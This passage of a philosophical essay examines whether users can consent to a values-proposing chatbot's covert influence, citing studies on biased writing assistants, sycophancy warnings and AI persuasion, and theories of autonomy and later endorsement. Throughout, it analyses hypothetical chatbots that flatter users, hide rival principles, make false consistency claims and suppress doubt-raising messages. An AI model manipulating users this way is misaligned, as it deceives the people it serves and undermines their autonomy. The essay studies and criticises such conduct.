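Unlike Anne, who doesn't know what she is buying, the passer-by knows exactly what she is giving and could walk on. Mandava and Millum still think all three kinds of manipulation disrespect people's autonomy. They allow the motivational and circumstantial kinds only if the result is good enough and nobody could achieve it by ethically better means. A company would rarely have that excuse, because it could simply ask. Dr Khan's trial might at least help other patients.

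Consent can be flawed because of the preferences behind it. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the formation of preferences* (2026) argues that it can be wrong to accept what people offer out of self-denying preferences, even if they endorse those preferences. Similarly, a user's willingness to let a chatbot define her values might come from months of hearing how well it understands her.

### Agreeing to what one cannot see

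Some people may want hidden influence, as Samantha perhaps did. Suppose the woman agrees to it and the chatbot then announces, "I am about to call you compassionate so that you will accept A." She now knows what the compliment is for, so the influence is no longer covert. If the chatbot had only told her at the start, "I may use psychological techniques," the purpose of the compliment would stay hidden, but it is doubtful that she agreed to be influenced this way.

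The magic show suggests a middle way. The spectators know what kind of thing the magician will do but not when or how. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that secretly adapt to signals from a user's body, similarly notes that disclosure may reveal a tactic without revealing when or how the system adapted a particular reply. A chatbot could likewise say, "I will sometimes praise you to make you more willing to accept a principle, and I won't point it out when I do." This is specific enough for her to agree to, but she still wouldn't recognise each instance.

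But unlike a magic show, which ends, a value that someone has adopted continues to guide her. She can withdraw her consent only if she sees a reason to, and she won't see one if the influence stays hidden. A company could reduce the problem by setting an end date and then showing her a record of every technique it used.

False statements are harder to justify by her agreement. If the chatbot warns her that some of what it says about her judgments will be untrue, she can't rely on the rest either. She came to learn something about herself, and the warning defeats that purpose whether or not she accepts it.

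### Three things the woman might agree to

How much the company may do depends on which permission it asked for.

| She agrees to | This covers | This does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| "Put my values into words" | Reading her verdicts, drafting principles and rewording them | Hiding B and C, or choosing A because it is popular |
| "Show me the principle that most people with my verdicts accept" | Choosing A for its popularity | Saying that her verdicts commit her to A, or flattering her into accepting it |
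| "Influence me in whatever way works" | Praise and pressure, and perhaps omissions | Aims that the company kept to itself |

A person's agreement to have her values put into words doesn't justify the company in influencing them without telling her. She agreed on the assumption that the values described would be her own. Her agreement even strengthens her complaint, because the company accepted one job and did another.

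Stating the rule does more to make the influence acceptable, because it tells her why she is seeing A. Choosing by popularity is still careless by Klenk's standard, but she has arguably given up her right to object to it. Her consent could even cover D (deception is wrong unless it is a kindness to the person deceived), which gives the wrong verdict on the burglar. But she would have to understand that a popular principle may not fit her verdicts, which the company could explain in one sentence.

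Agreeing to "whatever way works" resembles Samantha's agreement with her hypnotist, except that Samantha chose the result, and everyone can tell whether she still smokes. The woman asked what she values, so she hasn't chosen a result, and the company counts a method as working if she says yes. She would be handing over the choice of the goal as well as the means. She can waive her right to complain about a false statement, but her permission can't make it true that A lies behind her judgments.

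Her position would be closer to Samantha's if she asked for help being more honest with her partner. That request could cover well-timed praise for admitting something awkward, but not a campaign for A, which permits deceiving the partner whenever this does more good than harm.

### Does knowing about the influence help?

Research on biased writing assistants, like the one in the social media experiment, gives little support to the hope that people who know about an influence can resist it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an assistant offered biased completions, and their attitudes moved towards its position. According to Scientific American, even people who used none of its text shifted.

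PsyPost reports that in the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them.

Warnings about flattery also did little to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it slightly less objective, but they were about as convinced as the others that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends.

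Other studies found that warnings do help. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. All of them got the same chatbot, but what they learned about it differed:

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
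| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 |

People learned nothing new from the label, since 98 to 99% in every group knew they were talking to an AI. The longer notice quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its instruction to hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which of these details made the difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, in which even general warnings cut the chatbot's effect by about 46%. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people followed fewer wrong medical suggestions when the researchers stressed how often the AI erred.

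One possible explanation is that a warning helps people argue back, which is easier to do against an argument for a policy than against a compliment or a suggested ending to their own sentence. The completions in the writing study had more influence than the same suggestions shown as fixed text, so some of the effect came through people's own writing. A proposed principle resembles both the compliment and the completion, because it concerns the user herself and she is supposed to end up saying it in her own voice. No study has tested warnings on such proposals, but a company shouldn't assume that a notice would protect its users.

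Consent can be valid even when people can't resist what they agree to. Patients agree to an anaesthetic because they won't be able to resist it. But they know this, and someone who presses "I agree" because she expects to notice and ignore any steering has misunderstood what she is agreeing to. The notice should therefore include a warning that knowing about the influence may not weaken it. Less persuasion also isn't always better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence, so some of the people who resisted it may have dismissed good arguments.

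### Choosing an AI and being changed by it

People who freely choose an influence may change at least as much as people who get it against their wishes. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so many people got the one they hadn't chosen. Each chat lasted five minutes, and the analysis covered 944 people in two experiments.

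People who had chosen the AI and were given it rated the conversation better than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human but were given the AI mostly did not. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both cases. Yet 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Talking to the AI had this effect whichever partner people had originally wanted.

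In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Neither share changed much among participants told to discuss impersonal topics.

None of this shows that the AI manipulated anyone. After the conversation, people thought it was more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, which is a sensible reason to choose it again. Talking to a human also made people more likely to choose a human. The studies didn't assign people their original preference, so those who chose AI may have rated it higher because they already liked AI, not because they had chosen it. The studies also measured what people said they would do, not whom they later turned to.

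For a company that proposes values, the results are mainly a reason to be careful with its satisfaction scores. Users who signed up willingly may rate the service highly, but that wouldn't show that it influenced them less than it influenced people whose employer had signed them up.

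## Whether later endorsement shows that no manipulation took place

A company can also defend itself by pointing to how people feel afterwards. Suppose the chatbot showed the woman only A (more harm than good), and six months later she says she is glad it did. She has thought about A, lives by it, and wouldn't go back. The company concludes that nobody manipulated her, because surely she would have noticed by now if A weren't really hers, and nobody can judge what she values better than she can.

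Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges in a similar way, saying that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) admits that this test works better in some cases than in others. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so he is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. His later approval matches what he wanted all along. Mary has no earlier preference between health plans. A default rule puts her in a cheap plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If the default had been an expensive plan with broad cover, she would have liked that too. The test doesn't show which plan is better for her, although it would rule out one that she disliked.

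### People who would be glad either way

If the woman is like Mary, she would have been just as glad of C (facts that someone has a claim to). The company could find out how common this is by randomly assigning users to see only A or only C. Suppose that six months later, 85% of the first group are glad of A and 80% of the second are glad of C. Then at least 65% of users (85 + 80 − 100) would have been glad of whichever one they saw. So at least 76% of the users who were glad of A (65 / 85) would also have been glad of C.

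Their satisfaction is still some evidence in A's favor, since it shows that A isn't making them miserable. But people can be reasonably happy with either of two principles, as they can with either of two careers. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein 2025) makes this point about life-changing experiences, where people might be happy whichever way they chose. If people would have approved of either choice, their approval can't show that the system chose well.

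Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows that later approval can support contradictory advice. If someone will be glad of her choice whether or not she does something, this reasoning supports both doing it and not doing it.

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) applies this to decisions people make for others. One of her examples is an old French circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it wouldn't have justified breaking his son's legs. The son might have been making the best of the few options he had left, and he could also have been glad if he had grown up with sound legs.

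Howard therefore wants to compare the person's likely attitudes under each alternative. Gladness supports a decision if the person would also have reasonably regretted the opposite one. The woman is glad of A but might not have regretted getting C instead, so this comparison doesn't favour A. Howard adds that an inconclusive result means only that the decision needs other grounds, not that both options are equally good.

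### When the principle judges its own proposal

Another problem arises if the chatbot has influenced the standards the woman uses when she approves of A. Howard discusses a case from Rawls in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs, and the patient later approves of the treatment. The psychiatrist can defend the treatment as permissible by saying that she'll be glad of it. But if she'll be glad only because he treated her, he has explained her approval without justifying what he did.

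The circle is unusually easy to see in the woman's case, because the principles are about deception. Suppose she learns that the company hid the other principles to make its software simpler, and she regards this as deception. Her verdict then depends on which principle she has accepted:

| Principle she accepted | Was it wrong to hide the others? |
|---|---|
| A: more harm than good | Not if she sees more benefit than harm in it |
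| B: the deceiver's own gain | Yes, the company did it for its own convenience |
| C: facts that someone has a claim to | Yes, she had a claim to them for a decision of her own |

Users who were shown principle A will therefore judge a company most leniently for hiding rival principles. If the company had shown one of them only principle C, she might have been glad of C and still objected to how she got it.

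But her approval of A need not be entirely circular. She has other standards that the chatbot may not have changed, such as her views on loyalty, and she may be able to use them to defend A. Howard argues similarly against Rawls that the patient may have developed reasons for her new belief that don't depend on the treatment, even though the treatment caused her to have them.

### Does it matter how a value arose?

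The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks present endorsement can be enough. People have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to give in to the craving. On his view, someone acts freely if she wholeheartedly wants to act on the desire that moves her. Mele (2025) quotes him in *Moral Responsibility* as saying that, provided the person's desires and attitudes fit together reasonably well, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

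The woman meets this standard if she wants to live by A and has no reservations about it. But Frankfurt's theory is about her freedom and responsibility. It implies that she is responsible for the lies she tells because of A, not that the chatbot treated her properly. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt can say both that A is now fully hers and that the chatbot manipulated her into accepting it.

Many philosophers also doubt that endorsement is enough for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives the objection that brainwashing could produce the endorsement as well as the desire. Requiring the person to endorse her endorsement doesn't help, because the second endorsement would need checking too, and so on without end.

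Mele thinks that history matters. In his main kind of example, an exceptionally kind person has worked hard to become kind. Overnight, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. She may have no reservations at all, but Mele thinks she isn't responsible for what she does. He proposes that people are not responsible for an action if

- for years, their values kept them from even wanting to do such a thing,
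- they were responsible for having those values,
- manipulators have just reversed the values, suddenly and without consent, and
- their old values can no longer help them to act otherwise.

The woman's case is much milder. She had already excused some lies told out of kindness, and the chatbot didn't erase whatever had made her doubt other such lies. Under Mele's conditions, she has no excuse for the lies she tells because of A, but the company isn't excused either.

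In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman proposes a test that applies more easily to small changes. Under this test, a trait isn't autonomous if the person would disavow it on learning how it came about. He imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten. Her devotion fails the test if she would reject it on learning this. In Christman's earlier theory, the test was whether she would have resisted the process. The two tests can give different results because she may hate what happened and still want to keep the trait.

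Christman's test is lenient, since a trait fails it only if the woman feels deeply alienated from that trait. Quante (2012) objects in *Autonomous by default* that milder conflicts can undermine autonomy too. If the woman learned that the chatbot had chosen A for its popularity, she might feel uneasy about A without wanting to be rid of it, and Christman would still count A as autonomous.

Christman still requires undistorted reflection, and his examples of distorting factors include drugs, intimidation, and an education that gives people little chance to ask questions. It is hard to say whether a screen showing only one principle belongs on that list. Theories that consider a person's history generally have this difficulty, because they must separate influences that undermine self-government from those that don't without assuming the distinction they are meant to explain.

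### Attention, fear and missing alternatives

In his Blog of the APA essay on consent, Richard Pettigrew considers preferences that arise under unjust social pressure but that people genuinely hold and endorse on reflection. He argues that some of these preferences support consent well and others poorly, depending on how the pressure worked.

Fear can shape what a person sincerely wants. A woman whose family punished her for wanting anything for herself may come to sincerely want others to have what they want, because she might slip up if she only pretended. A lack of information can also shape a person's values. Someone who has heard all his life that only productive lives have value may agree to a very risky operation because his illness will stop him from working. Pettigrew thinks neither person's consent is fully effective.

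Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who has never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and from society. While looking after the child, Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull and repetitive as a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, he considers the consent fully effective, although the pressure was unjust. Holt's preference differs because it came from paying attention to parenting itself, which left Holt free to decide what to make of it. People who are afraid have little room to make up their own minds, while people who are missing information may have that room but lack the alternatives they need.

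This distinction matters when a system acts on a principle. Suppose an assistant asks the woman whether it may tell her sick aunt a comforting lie, and she agrees because of A. If she accepted A after thinking about the doctor who hid a grim prognosis, and about what his patient might have done with his last months, she was considering deception itself, and her consent to the lie looks sound. If she accepted A because it was the only principle on the screen, her consent is weaker, even if she endorses A just as firmly.

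The comparison has limits, because Pettigrew's patient heard the same message from novels, films, schools and parents, but the woman could close the chatbot and look elsewhere. Looking at cases isn't always enough either, because a system can choose them. If it shows her ten lies that hurt nobody, she may think hard about each one and arrive at A without considering a patient who asked how long he had left, whereas Holt at least knew what life without a child was like.

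Fear could also lead the woman to endorse a principle sincerely. If her employer signed her up and can read her profile, sincerely adopting a principle the employer likes would be safer than pretending to hold it. If an auditor then asked whether she really held it, she would honestly say yes.

### More demanding kinds of endorsement

The company could tell the woman how it selected A and ask whether she still endorses it. If her approval depended on not knowing this, the test would reveal it. But people may pass the test because the influence worked too well. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, raises this problem for a similar proposal by Robert Young. Conditioning can be so strong that people still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. The woman could pass without strong conditioning, because A permits concealment when it does more good than harm.

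People can also fail this test for irrelevant reasons. Another user might compare A, B and C for a week and choose A, then drop it in disgust when she learns that the company's owner also sells cigarettes. That wouldn't show that the company manipulated her. Christman's requirement of undistorted reflection could exclude some such reactions, but then someone would have to check separately whether her reflection was distorted, which her endorsement was supposed to make unnecessary.

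Alternatively, before proposing anything, the company could ask the woman whether she would want to live by A and what she thinks of the doctor, and record her answers. The proposal can't have influenced those answers. But this test gives the wrong result when people change their minds because they have learned something. Jonathan, in another of Sunstein's examples, likes talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings convince him that it is too dangerous. He might have disliked the warnings beforehand, but if they were accurate, that isn't evidence of manipulation.

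The earlier self can also approve of a result that someone achieved through manipulation. For example, the woman might have been happy to pick A from a full list and still have been pushed into it by the false claim about consistency.

The company could instead wait a year, show her B and C, and have a different system interview her. This is the most useful of the three tests in practice because it gives a passing mood time to fade, supplies the missing alternatives, and reduces her dependence on one company's software. But Christman points out that brainwashers could condition someone so severely that she went on developing her whole life as they intended. Less dramatically, a year of messages written according to A may have made A hers, much as the children became tidier after being told they were tidy. The second system may also favour A if it too has learned from what users accept.

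A value also doesn't have to last to be genuine. Suppose a man adopts C after long thought. Two years later, his mother develops dementia and asks every day when her dead husband is coming home. He starts telling her comforting lies and gives up C. His change of mind doesn't show that C was never his, or that anyone manipulated him into it.

Even if an AI proposes a principle fairly, it may then use unfair means to keep the person endorsing it. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's point that full autonomy also concerns how people continue to hold their attitudes. The woman might choose A from a complete list, and her assistant might then hide every message that could make her doubt it. She would still endorse A a year later, partly because the assistant had kept her from reconsidering.

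### The objection from ordinary upbringing

Most people's upbringing would fail some of these tests. Parents rarely present a four-year-old with rival principles about lying. They teach honesty through praise and scolding, and when the child grows up, she approves of her honesty by standards they taught her. If being taught this way makes her endorsement worthless, hardly anyone's values are their own.

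Pettigrew can answer that outside influence helps to form nearly all preferences, so what matters is how it works, not whether it is present. Michael McKenna goes further and argues that it makes no difference how children get their first values, because they have no control over them either way. Mele disagrees. He imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who is just becoming responsible for what he does. Overnight, manipulators replace his values with those of a rascal, and the next morning he is gleefully unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. Mickey wasn't yet morally responsible for his kind values, but he had helped to shape them by learning from the results of what he did.

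Parents also have to give a child some values before she can compare any, whereas the woman already had firm verdicts. Upbringing takes years, during which a child hears from other people and notices when her parents don't follow their own rules. Where parents or schools punish questions and keep other views out, we can reasonably criticise the upbringing too.

That criticism doesn't oblige anyone to give up the values they grew up with. Christman observes that a person may find her upbringing too restrictive and still accept how she turned out. The woman can likewise keep A and complain about how the chatbot got her to accept it.
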